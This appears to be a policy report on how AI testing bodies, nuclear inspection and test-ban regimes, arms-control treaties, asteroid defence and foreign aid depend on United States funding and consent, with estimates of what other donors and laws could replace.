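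CAISI receives $10 million a year. A loan from a federal technology fund raises this to about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.) CAISI's staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI.

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before the public can use them. It had signed similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could find out, for example, how much a model could explain about making a pathogen if somebody got past its safeguards. The agreements allow testing on classified systems, and experts from other agencies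 take part.

All of this is voluntary, and the centre has lost two directors this year. In April the White House removed Collin Burns four days after he started, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, a company the administration disliked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. In May the Commerce Department removed details of the company agreements from its website. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

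The centre also has little influence over decisions. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that the outcome depended on a contest among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

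In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), two former officials said anonymously that officials at the centre have recently had to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, since closer ties to the White House can increase an agency's influence while reducing its independence.

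Congress may make the centre more secure. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules currently permit. A broader draft bill would authorise $100 million, but most Democrats objected to its clause overriding state laws. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026), which reports the hopes of the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, notes that Democrats take over the majority in January 2027. Trump could still veto any bill.

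### Britain's institute and the international network

The UK AI Security Institute has more than three times the centre's staff and, by Transformer's figures, almost six times its funding. The Associated Press puts the institute's budget at eight times the centre's. The ratios differ because Transformer counts the loan in the centre's funding, but both imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year on the institute.

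Britain has few frontier laboratories, so the British institute mainly tests American models, with access that the companies grant voluntarily. The documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that the American centre found. This suggests that the British testers are more useful, but companies choose what to publish and may leave out anything the centre told them about classified work.

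The United States and Britain agreed in 2024 to share research and testing, and their institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model that year. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, and it was the network's first chair. The ten founding members included Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission, but not China.

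In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. Britain had already dropped "safety" from its own institute's name in February 2025, and the United States did the same in June. The new name describes the members' main work, comparing testing methods and running joint exercises. The United States has remained a member, perhaps because a network for measurement fits its policy better than one for safety.

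The network shows that another country can quickly take over leadership of a network with few staff and a small budget. This network's members still need American companies to give them access, which a British coordinator cannot arrange for all of them.

### Reports, panels and summits

The International AI Safety Report is AI's closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it, more than 100 experts contribute, and the British government provides the secretariat. The United States took part in the first edition, published in January 2025. It commented on drafts of the second, published in February 2026, but declined to endorse it. Many of the report's authors still came from American universities, much as American scientists still write for the IPCC. The report depends on the United States mainly for evidence, because much of what is known about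 frontier models comes from American companies' own disclosures.

The United States went further in opposing the UN's work on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 it approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve as individuals, so the panel still includes two academics at American universities. The UN scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. Neither body can bind a government or a company, so American opposition has not stopped them, but it makes companies less likely to act on their recommendations.

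American policy has been less consistent at the AI summits. The Biden administration signed the declaration at the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025, as did Britain. A year later in New Delhi, the United States joined more than 80 countries in signing a declaration without binding commitments, while Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the country totally rejected global governance of AI. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

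Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He has preferred to deal directly with AI companies and China.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, describes four layers of control:

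- controls that monitor models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and any attempt to enter systems without permission
- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the team's and the auditor's reports

Nothing in the accord is legally binding, and it leaves legislation for later. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the federal centre, has not signed it. Biden obtained similar voluntary promises in 2023, but most of them did not go as far as the accord's provisions for board committees and outside auditors.

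On 3 December the companies met officials and accepted some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees review compliance by the same date. As 2026 ends, the accord's first real test is still weeks away.

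No layer of the accord involves a government, American or foreign. Each company chooses its own auditor and can presumably replace one it dislikes. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, asked what role remains for government testers if companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outsiders. People in other countries use the same models, so they also depend on how well these controls work.

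### The dialogue with China

Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments had held one formal meeting on AI before, in Geneva in 2024.

Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Without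 an agreed threshold, each side can decide that its own incidents are too small to report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement, but VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains this. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI in general to remain under human control, without mentioning the military. Biden and Xi did put in writing in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

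Bessent's wording is also easy to satisfy, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in ten seconds is "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine.

United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round of the dialogue in September and that the next was set for 27 November. The outcome of the November round had not been widely reported by early December. The newspaper also reported that preparations were part of the two countries' trade talks. This helps because those talks are already held regularly, but it exposes the dialogue to trade disputes, such as the one over the new chip rules of 16 November, which China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed.

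### If federal support for testing ended

If the administration stopped funding the centre in 2027 and its staff left, the money would be the easiest part to replace. Britain could provide $10–15 million by raising its own institute's budget by between an eighth and a sixth, and one large donor could also provide that amount.

Finding a dangerous flaw in a model is close to a best-shot good, because one competent tester is enough if the company then fixes it. A second tester still helps by catching what the first one missed. Take some invented figures. The British institute has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw and the American centre a 30% chance, and each searches independently:

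- Both test: 1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 72% chance that someone finds it
- Only the British institute tests: 60%
- Only the American centre tests: 30%
- Neither tests: 0%

On these figures, closing the centre would lower the detection rate by 12 percentage points. The true drop might be smaller, because testers who use similar methods tend to miss the same things. It might be larger for flaws that only people with access to American secrets would recognise, such as a model's ability to supply a missing step in a nuclear weapon design. Charities and foreign institutes could not easily replace classified testing.

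The centre's low standing also limits the immediate damage from losing it. If the president's advisers paid little attention to its tests when they made the decisions on Mythos and Fable, they could have made the same decisions without it. But a later president who wanted to act on test results would first have to rebuild the team, and until then the United States would have nobody to send to Shenzhen or Geneva to explain how it tests models.

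Standards for testing AI agents would also suffer. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing agents in the real world, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. Older tests check whether the agent booked the right flight but miss serious mistakes it made along the way. NIST is the obvious American body to write a standard. European or international standards bodies could do it instead, but American companies would have less reason to adopt theirs.

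The outcome would be much worse if the administration also restricted foreign access. In 2026 it showed that it was willing to put export controls on individual models. If such an order barred the British institute from a model, the chance of an outside government finding the flaw would drop from 60% to zero, even if Britain had not cut the institute's budget. The administration has given no sign of wanting to exclude British testers, and American companies benefit from their work, so this is only a possibility. Still, even a well-funded, well-staffed British institute can depend on an American decision for access to models.

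### What could laws and promises still do?

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents, test models itself, require companies to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply because the companies sell in Europe, so the Commission doesn't need the US government's permission.

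The European Commission's power over an AI company under the AI Act depends on the company wanting European customers. A developer can keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, and the Commission has little power over a model that a company uses only internally. American officials could help the Commission by sharing test results, or hinder it. In 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies. Similar threats helped to postpone the shipping measures, but that decision needed many governments' votes, while the AI Act is already law.

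American states can regulate AI laboratories directly, since most are in California. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois goes further by requiring safety audits, and in October California created a process for validating AI auditors, Crowell & Moring reported.

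These laws would survive the end of federal testing, and people abroad would benefit from better-run laboratories. But state officials generally can't see classified information, and the fines are small for companies this rich (at most $1 million per violation in California). The federal government could also block the laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them. Some members of Congress are instead considering the FRONTIER Act, which would make many of the same requirements federal law.

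Britain's institute could continue to find flaws and publish research, but it has no power to delay a release. If a company ignored its findings or refused it access to the next model, the British government could complain or try to pass a law covering models sold in Britain. The institute's influence comes mostly from the quality of its work, which gives companies a reason to keep giving it access.

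Company commitments would lapse most easily. Companies can limit what outside evaluators see and end the arrangement at any time. Joint commitments could be stronger, since no company would lose business to a less careful rival, and the accord provides for regular meetings to set standards. But plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development. A clear federal exemption for safety agreements would remove that risk, but companies, states and foreign governments cannot grant one.

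## How far do nuclear-risk and asteroid-defence institutions depend on the United States?

Nuclear arms control depends on American consent even more directly than AI testing does, because the United States has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals and nobody can inspect it without American permission. Asteroid defence needs little permission from anyone, but the United States has paid for nearly all of it.

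### The nuclear inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly making them with uranium or plutonium from power stations and laboratories. Its inspectors measure the material, compare it with each country's accounts, and install cameras and seals. They carry out almost 3,000 field checks a year, according to The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (2026). This work, known as safeguards, underpins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

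The United States pays a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sets the total for 2026 at about €439 million, of which €172 million is for safeguards. The American share is about €110 million, and the other members would have to pay a third more to cover it. The United States has usually made voluntary contributions too, about $95 million a year between 2017 and 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions* (2021).

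The Trump administration has treated the IAEA better than the UN itself. In September 2025 the State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025) promised to pay all of the $33 million the United States still owed the agency, but none of the $270 million it owed the UN's regular budget.

The IAEA still ran short of cash in 2026. In May the EU complained that members owed €124 million, nearly a third of the dues for 2025. It then warned the agency's board that the money would last only until mid-August. More than half the members had not yet paid for 2026, including some of the largest contributors. China, which pays about a fifth of the budget, has also been paying late.

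Since the 1980s the United States has paid about 70% of its dues a year late, so about €77 million of the current bill would be late even in a normal year. The only penalty is that members more than two years behind lose their voting rights, so a country can always owe a year's dues and keep its vote. The EU supports raising the agency's cash reserve to a twelfth of its regular budget, or about €37 million, which would cover a third of the American dues.

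Late US payments can stop weapons inspections. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the ban on those weapons, had used up its €8 million reserve by November 2026. By October, the United States had paid only a fifth of its €17 million bill, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The organisation's head planned to pause operations in December, which may interrupt the destruction of chemical weapons in Syria.

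### Instruments, training and intelligence

Much American support for the IAEA does not pass through the agency's budget. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, has hosted training for IAEA inspectors for decades. They learn to measure uranium and plutonium inside a closed container from the radiation the material gives off. *International Safeguards at Los Alamos* describes this method as part of every inspector's training.

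Instruments that measure neutrons are important to the IAEA, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Annual Highlights 2017* also claims that the laboratory invented or developed nearly all of those the agency uses. The laboratory was promoting its own work, but few others could make a similar claim. There are also few alternative sites for training on real plutonium, because a site must hold plutonium and admit foreigners. Sample analysis is easier to replace. Lawrence Livermore, in the United States, checks dust that inspectors collect for traces of secret nuclear work, but so do laboratories in Europe, Japan and elsewhere, including the IAEA's own near Vienna.

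The International Atomic Energy Agency buys satellite images but has no spies, so it relies on governments for tips about hidden sites. American intelligence supplied part of the evidence behind its long investigation of Iran's past weapons research. Such tips can be badly wrong, and in March 2003 the agency concluded that documents the United States had given it about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. Its inspectors were useful in that case because they could contradict the United States, their largest donor.

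Money also can't get inspectors into a country that refuses them or a site that is under attack. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and IAEA inspectors had to leave, though they have continued to inspect the Russian-supplied power station at Bushehr. The five-yearly review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in spring 2026 ended without an agreed document for the third time running. The Arms Control Association, an American group that supports such treaties, thought it could have gone worse, since some observers had feared that Iran would leave the treaty.

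### A detection network for a treaty not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It can take effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed the treaty but have not ratified it, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

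The treaty requires its detection system to be ready on the day it takes effect, so the signatories had to start building before the last ratification. They set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996, usually known as the CTBTO, which has run the system ever since. The system now has more than 300 monitoring stations, which also help to warn of tsunamis.

The CTBTO's network has four types of station, which detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Explosions and earthquakes produce different patterns of waves because an explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake makes two blocks of rock slide past each other. The radioactive material can confirm that an explosion was nuclear. The network detected all six North Korean tests, and the CTBTO says it can detect explosions equivalent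 to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. But the organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force.

The United States owes more than a fifth of the CTBTO's dues and hosts more than thirty of the stations and laboratories in its monitoring network, some on remote Pacific islands. The Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, objects that the Pentagon also spends millions of dollars a year running the American stations, and wants the CTBTO to pay most of that cost.

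The United States had not paid its 2025 dues to the CTBTO in full by the end of that year, although 104 other states had, according to the organisation's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). It had also not paid its 2026 dues in full by 21 June, when 91 other states had. The EU has warned about unpaid dues and a budget that does not rise with inflation.

The United States has little to lose by paying late. By 2007 it had lost its vote in the commission over arrears, and American officials who opposed the treaty pointed out that it would still receive the stations' data, according to The Washington Times (2007). Other members could cover the missing dues, which come to tens of millions of dollars a year, but they couldn't easily replace stations on American territory.

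### American statements on testing

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. In late October 2025 Trump wrote that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department would carry out any test, said the plans involved no nuclear explosions.

In February 2026 a senior State Department official accused China of secretly carrying out an explosive nuclear test in June 2020, which China denied. The CTBTO's network had recorded two very small tremors twelve seconds apart on the day of the alleged test, but they were too weak for it to identify the cause. The network cannot reliably detect explosions this small, so such an accusation is hard to prove or disprove without visiting the site. In April the CTBTO's head warned the United States and Russia against testing,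 according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

Supporters of a return to nuclear testing argue that the United States shouldn't be the only country that refrains from all nuclear test explosions. The main objection is that the United States would gain least from renewed testing. It has carried out more than 1,000 tests, compared with China's 45, and can use the results in computer simulations to check its weapons. If an American test led China to resume testing, Chinese designers would probably learn more than American ones.

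### What ended with New START

New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia, which together own more than 85% of the world's nuclear warheads. It took effect in February 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026. It had three main parts:

- Limits: each side could deploy 1,550 long-range warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and own 800 launchers and bombers in all.
- Inspections: each side could make up to 18 visits a year to the other's bases, where its inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it.
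- Data: the two sides exchanged full lists of their forces twice a year and notified each other of changes in between, more than 25,000 times altogether.

Most of this had stopped well before February 2026. The two governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never restarted them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, blaming American support for Ukraine, and the United States then withheld its own data. Both said they would keep to the limits, so expiry mainly ended those limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which Presidents Biden and Putin had used in 2021.

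Putin proposed in September 2025 that both sides keep to the limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea but never formally agreed, and on the day the treaty expired he called for a new and better one. No treaty has replaced it. The two countries still have a 1988 agreement to warn each other of missile launches, and they watch each other by satellite. Satellite images show silos and submarines, but not how many warheads each missile carries. An American Trident missile can carry eight and usually carries four or five, so either side could add many warheads without building new missiles.

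American critics of New START objected, with reason, that it left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's entire arsenal, which has grown to about 600 warheads. China refuses to join talks while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Supporters of the limits replied that capping Russia's largest weapons was worthwhile even without China.

No other donor can save a treaty like this. Inspections cost very little by military standards, and Norway could easily pay for all of them, but only the United States can let a Russian inspector into a missile base in Montana. Russia's consent is just as necessary, and Russia was the first to suspend the treaty. Other countries can host talks or work on verification methods. Britain and Norway, for example, have tested ways for inspectors to confirm that a warhead has been dismantled without learning how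 it was built.

### Securing nuclear material abroad

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, American programmes paid to dismantle its missiles and improve locks and alarms at nuclear sites, and helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the nuclear weapons on their territory. American teams have also removed uranium and plutonium from research reactors around the world so that thieves or terrorists can't use them.

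Congress gave the Energy Department's nonproliferation programmes about $2.4 billion for the 2026 budget year. Much of this pays for research and domestic emergency teams, and roughly half a billion dollars goes to protecting material and catching smugglers. The Pentagon's older programme gets about $280 million, down from about $350 million a year earlier. The IAEA's own nuclear security fund relies mostly on voluntary contributions.

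Other rich countries could pay for guards and alarms at nuclear sites, but few have as much experience moving weapons-grade uranium as the United States. The host government must also agree to the help. Russia ended most of its nuclear-security cooperation with the United States in late 2014, while American money was still available.

### Finding asteroids

Surveys funded by NASA, the American space agency, have found more than nine-tenths of the 40,000 or so known near-Earth objects. These are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them within about 50 million kilometres of Earth's orbit. Astronomers think they have found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, which could cause a worldwide disaster if they hit Earth. They think they have found fewer than half of the 25,000 or so that are more than 140 metres across, which could destroy a city or a region.

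NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find most of the rest. It will detect asteroids by their heat, because many are too dark to reflect much sunlight, and will search closer to the Sun's direction than ground telescopes can. NASA put the development cost at about $1.2 billion and plans to launch the telescope no earlier than September 2027. It had hoped for 2026, but in 2022 it cut the project's budget to pay for other missions. No other country had a similar telescope close to launch, so NASA's decision delayed the global search by more than a year.

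Observatories around the world send their asteroid sightings to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which NASA funds. Calculating the danger depends less on the United States, because NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) each estimate the chance of an impact and compare results. In December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope in Chile found an asteroid called 2024 YR4, whose estimated chance of hitting Earth in 2032 briefly rose to about 3%. European telescopes helped to show that it would miss.

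### Moving an asteroid

The United States is the only country that has moved an asteroid. On 26 September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately hit Dimorphos, an asteroid 160 metres across that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened its orbit of just under 12 hours by about 33 minutes, when NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success. The mission cost about $330 million.

DART changed the asteroid's speed by only about 2.7 millimetres a second. A small change in speed along an asteroid's path round the Sun also changes the length of its year, which makes its displacement grow at about three times the speed of the push:

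- Displacement per year: 3 × 0.0027 metres a second × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 256 kilometres
- Time to move it by one Earth radius: 6,371 ÷ 256 ≈ 25 years

The calculation is rough, and several impacts or a heavier spacecraft would shorten the time. But a country that can deflect asteroids still needs many years of warning, so it depends on the surveys too.

The other space agencies can each do part of the job:

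| | Finding asteroids | Reaching and moving them |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | A new wide-field telescope in Italy, and plans for an infrared space telescope in the 2030s | Hera, due to reach Dimorphos around the end of 2026 to study the effects of DART |
| China | Telescopes on the ground | Tianwen-2, launched in 2025 to collect samples, and an impact test planned for about 2027 |
| Japan | Small survey telescopes | Two missions that brought samples home, one of which fired a 2-kilogram projectile into an asteroid |

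Europe and Japan also plan a joint mission to Apophis, an asteroid that will pass close to Earth in April 2029. All three could probably build something like DART within several years if they had to. They haven't needed to, because deflection is a best-shot good and one capable country protected everyone. This was a sensible use of money for twenty years, but it left the world almost totally dependent on the United States.

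### Consent and spending

If Congress cancelled NEO Surveyor, ESA could afford to build a substitute, though it might take ten years. In November 2025 ESA's members promised it about €22 billion for the next few years, and NEO Surveyor's $1.2 billion cost is small by comparison. Only the American and Russian presidents could restore New START's limits, but they could do so within a day by promising to keep to them.

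The IAEA needs funding from its members and consent from the countries it inspects. Other members could replace the quarter of its budget that the United States provides, but inspectors cannot see Iran's damaged nuclear sites without Iran's permission.

Deflecting a dangerous asteroid would also need other countries' consent. Pushing an asteroid off course moves its predicted point of impact across the Earth's surface until it misses the planet, so a push that was too weak could save one country and endanger another. With only a few years' warning, a nuclear explosion might be the only method strong enough. A 1963 treaty forbids nuclear explosions in space, so even a government trying to protect everyone would have to break the treaty or first persuade the other parties to make an exception.

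## Who is replacing American support, and how could institutions depend on it less?

Other governments can send money in place of the United States, but they cannot consent to inspections on its behalf. In 2025, as the United States cut its aid, most other large donors cut theirs too.

### The other donors

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, keeps the standard figures on government aid. Aid from the 34 governments on its aid committee fell from $215.1 billion in 2024 to $174.3 billion in 2025, according to the OECD (2026). Adjusted for inflation and exchange rates, the drop was 23.1%, the largest on record. The table compares this drop with what other sources added. The first three rows are calculated from percentages in the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), and the last compares the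 Gates Foundation's budgets for 2024 and 2025.

| Source | Approximate change in 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | −$37 billion |
| The 33 other governments on the committee | −$12 billion |
| Twelve other governments that report to the OECD, including Qatar and the United Arab Emirates | +$0.6 billion |
| Gates Foundation | +$0.1 billion |

For every dollar the United States withdrew, the other committee members together withdrew about another 33 cents, whereas the voluntary-provision model predicts that they would give more. Chatham House, a British think tank, found that other countries have generally not tried to replace American aid, and that their response was weaker on aid than on climate, energy or finance.

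Other donors are cutting aid only partly because of the American example. Britain had already reduced its aid from 0.7% to 0.5% of national income before Trump returned, and now plans to reach 0.3% by 2027 to help pay for defence. Germany's development ministry has 30% less to spend than in 2022. *Rupture, Not Transition* (Fanjul, García-Vaz and colleagues, 2026) projects that French aid will fall by about a third between 2023 and 2026 and German aid by 37%. Some of the decline is lower spending on refugees inside donor countries, which counts as aid but doesn't fund services abroad. Germany cut its aid by 17.4% in the year it first became the largest donor, $135 million ahead of the United States.

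Fanjul and colleagues estimate that the British, French and German cuts could lead to more than 11.5 million extra deaths by 2030. They took their estimate of the effect of USAID's money from the earlier Lancet work, so their figure has the same problems. Oddly, their model also attributes fewer deaths to the German cut than to the French one, although the German cut is nearly three times as large in dollars.

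A few governments gave more, including Spain (up 10.7%) and Sweden (up 9.6%). The Irish Times' *Ireland and Spain only EU countries to increase development aid last year* (2026) counted Ireland among them, while the OECD has Irish aid falling by 22.5%. Both can be right, because the Irish foreign ministry's programme reached a record €807 million while spending on refugees at home dropped. Ireland is now the largest single-country donor to Sierra Leone, more because other donors have left than because of the size of the Irish budget.

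Core payments to the UN system fell by 27%, mostly because the United States cut its own by 87%. But core payments to the World Bank rose by 6.4%, and those to regional development banks by 11.9%. One possible reason is that votes at these banks depend largely on how much a country has paid in, whereas at the WHO each country has one vote however much it gives.

The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) expects aid to fall by a further 6.9% in 2026. That would take the total to about $152 billion, the lowest since 2014, according to Down To Earth's *Official development assistance to fall for third year in 2026*. Health aid is falling faster. The OECD projects that direct health aid from these governments will be 29% to 46% lower in 2026 than in 2024. IHME's figure shows a smaller fall because it also counts foundations and international funds. The OECD projects falls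 of 47% for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 54% for Uganda, the two countries that had Ebola outbreaks in 2026.

Rich governments could afford to give more aid. EconoTimes' *SIPRI Estimates a $179 Billion Gap Between Aid Needs and Commitments* (2026) reports that world military spending reached a record $2.9 trillion. That is nearly seventeen times what the committee's members gave in aid.

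### China and the Gulf states

In May 2025 China promised the WHO $500 million over five years, but it was unclear at the time whether this included its dues. China owes about 20% of the WHO's dues, roughly $138 million a year after the latest increase, or $690 million over five years. If the promise includes dues, it is less than China already had to pay. If it is in addition to dues, it adds $100 million a year, compared with the $570 million in voluntary money that the United States used to give.

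In May 2020 Xi Jinping pledged $2 billion over two years to help poorer countries through the COVID-19 pandemic. China does not report its aid to the OECD, so outsiders have struggled to find out how much of this it paid, and in what form.

The Gulf states do report their aid. The United Arab Emirates gave 55.5% more in 2025 and Qatar 23.4% more, but almost none of the increase went to international institutions. The Emirates spent it mainly on relief in Gaza and the West Bank, and Qatar cut its payments to international bodies while raising direct aid. Money for international bodies from the twelve governments outside the committee fell by 13.2%, part of what Health Policy Watch's *Record ODA Cuts* describes as a move towards country-to-country aid. Giving directly lets a government choose who benefits and take the credit, which it can't do by paying for a fifth of a disease-reporting system.

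Aid totals also leave out some of what poorer countries contribute. Eisentraut (2026) points out in *A European Strategy for the Global South* that the ten largest contributors of troops to UN peacekeeping are all from the Global South, as are the countries that host the most refugees. She thinks Europeans overlook this. In a 2025 survey, only a quarter of respondents in France, Germany and Italy thought it likely that China or other large non-Western powers would take on more responsibility if the United States stopped leading.

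### What foundations can pay for

The Gates Foundation is the largest private funder of global health. It plans to spend about $9 billion in 2026 and $200 billion by 2045, when it will close. In 2025 it pledged $1.6 billion to Gavi over five years and $912 million to the Global Fund over three. Both sums matched its previous pledges, so they are worth less after inflation. This steady funding is valuable, but it does not replace any of the lost American support.

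Foundations can replace all of a contribution when it is small. The clearest case is the American dues to the climate secretariat, about €9 million a year. Michael Bloomberg and other donors have promised to cover them and to keep up reporting on American emissions. Bloomberg also made up for missing American payments during Trump's first term, giving $4.5 million in 2018.

Foundations cannot make that reporting official, because nobody in Washington has to answer for a private estimate at a climate summit. They have no vote in the World Health Assembly, and they can't accept a national target, admit an inspector to a missile base or require a company to hand over the results of a safety test. Officials can decline to license a vaccine that a foundation has paid for. Foundations can also change their minds, and no legislature or electorate can overrule them.

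### Rebuilding without the United States

Butler (2026) gives the most detailed plan in *Saving global economic governance from the ‘Trump shock’*, written for Chatham House. He proposes a permanent "third pole" made up of the EU and the twelve members of the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that other governments rescued after Trump abandoned its predecessor in 2017. Together they produce 32% of world output, against 26% for the United States and 17% for China. The group would start with trade and move on to climate, financial stability and poverty. Butler would leave China out because it has used trade to punish other governments, its size would unbalance the group, and a Chinese attack on Taiwan would break the group up.

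Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, prefers separate coalitions for separate problems. Butler thinks that building a new one each time would use up officials' time, and that a standing group could trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. He concedes that American allies rely on American protection, which lets Washington put pressure on them. Japan in particular has no substitute in the short term. A plainer objection for health and science is that the proposed members are donors that are now cutting aid. In 2025 aid fell by 9.8% across the EU countries on the OECD committee, by 10.8% in Britain and by 5.6% in Japan. Butler's criteria for membership include a belief in helping to finance global public goods, but they don't specify an amount.

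Danny Quah, an economist in Singapore, would not look to middle powers at all to replace American support (*The Rest of Us*, 2026). He accepts Kindleberger's point that one large state can provide order more cheaply than many small ones, but thinks Kindleberger was wrong to treat that state's goodwill as fixed, because it depends on costs and benefits. The United States produced about half of the world's output in the 1940s and produces about a quarter now, so it gets a smaller share of the benefits of an order that has become more expensive to run. Middle powers' goodwill would weaken sooner, because they have less to spend.

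Quah puts his hopes in small states, which cannot prosper or protect themselves alone. He wants them to design institutions in which every member does better by keeping the rules than by breaking them, whatever the largest powers do. One of his examples is the appeals system for trade disputes that governments set up in 2020, after the United States had stopped the World Trade Organization's appeals body from working by blocking the appointment of judges. The new system has grown from 16 members to more than 53.

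But Quah's examples are mostly about trade, where members can shut out a country that breaks the rules. No one can exclude a country from the benefits of smallpox eradication. Small states may also gain very little from paying for international order, even if they need it most. If Singapore doubled its WHO dues, the organisation's income and Singapore's safety would hardly change. Quah's approach should work best where an institution has something to withhold, as in the Pandemic Agreement's planned exchange of virus samples for vaccines.

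In *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, Miles Kahler (2026), a political scientist at American University in Washington, is more cautious than either. He weighs whether to sustain, reform or transform the existing institutions, and finds weaknesses in all three groups that might do the work. Middle powers disagree with one another, and were split over fossil fuels at COP30. Most regional bodies are weak, and the West African one lost several members after military coups. Charities and companies depend on governments, as aid groups found when USAID closed. Kahler expects these substitutes to keep some cooperation alive until politics changes in the major powers. He also sees cases where American absence helps, and thinks governments could agree on the Pandemic Agreement only because the United States had left the talks.

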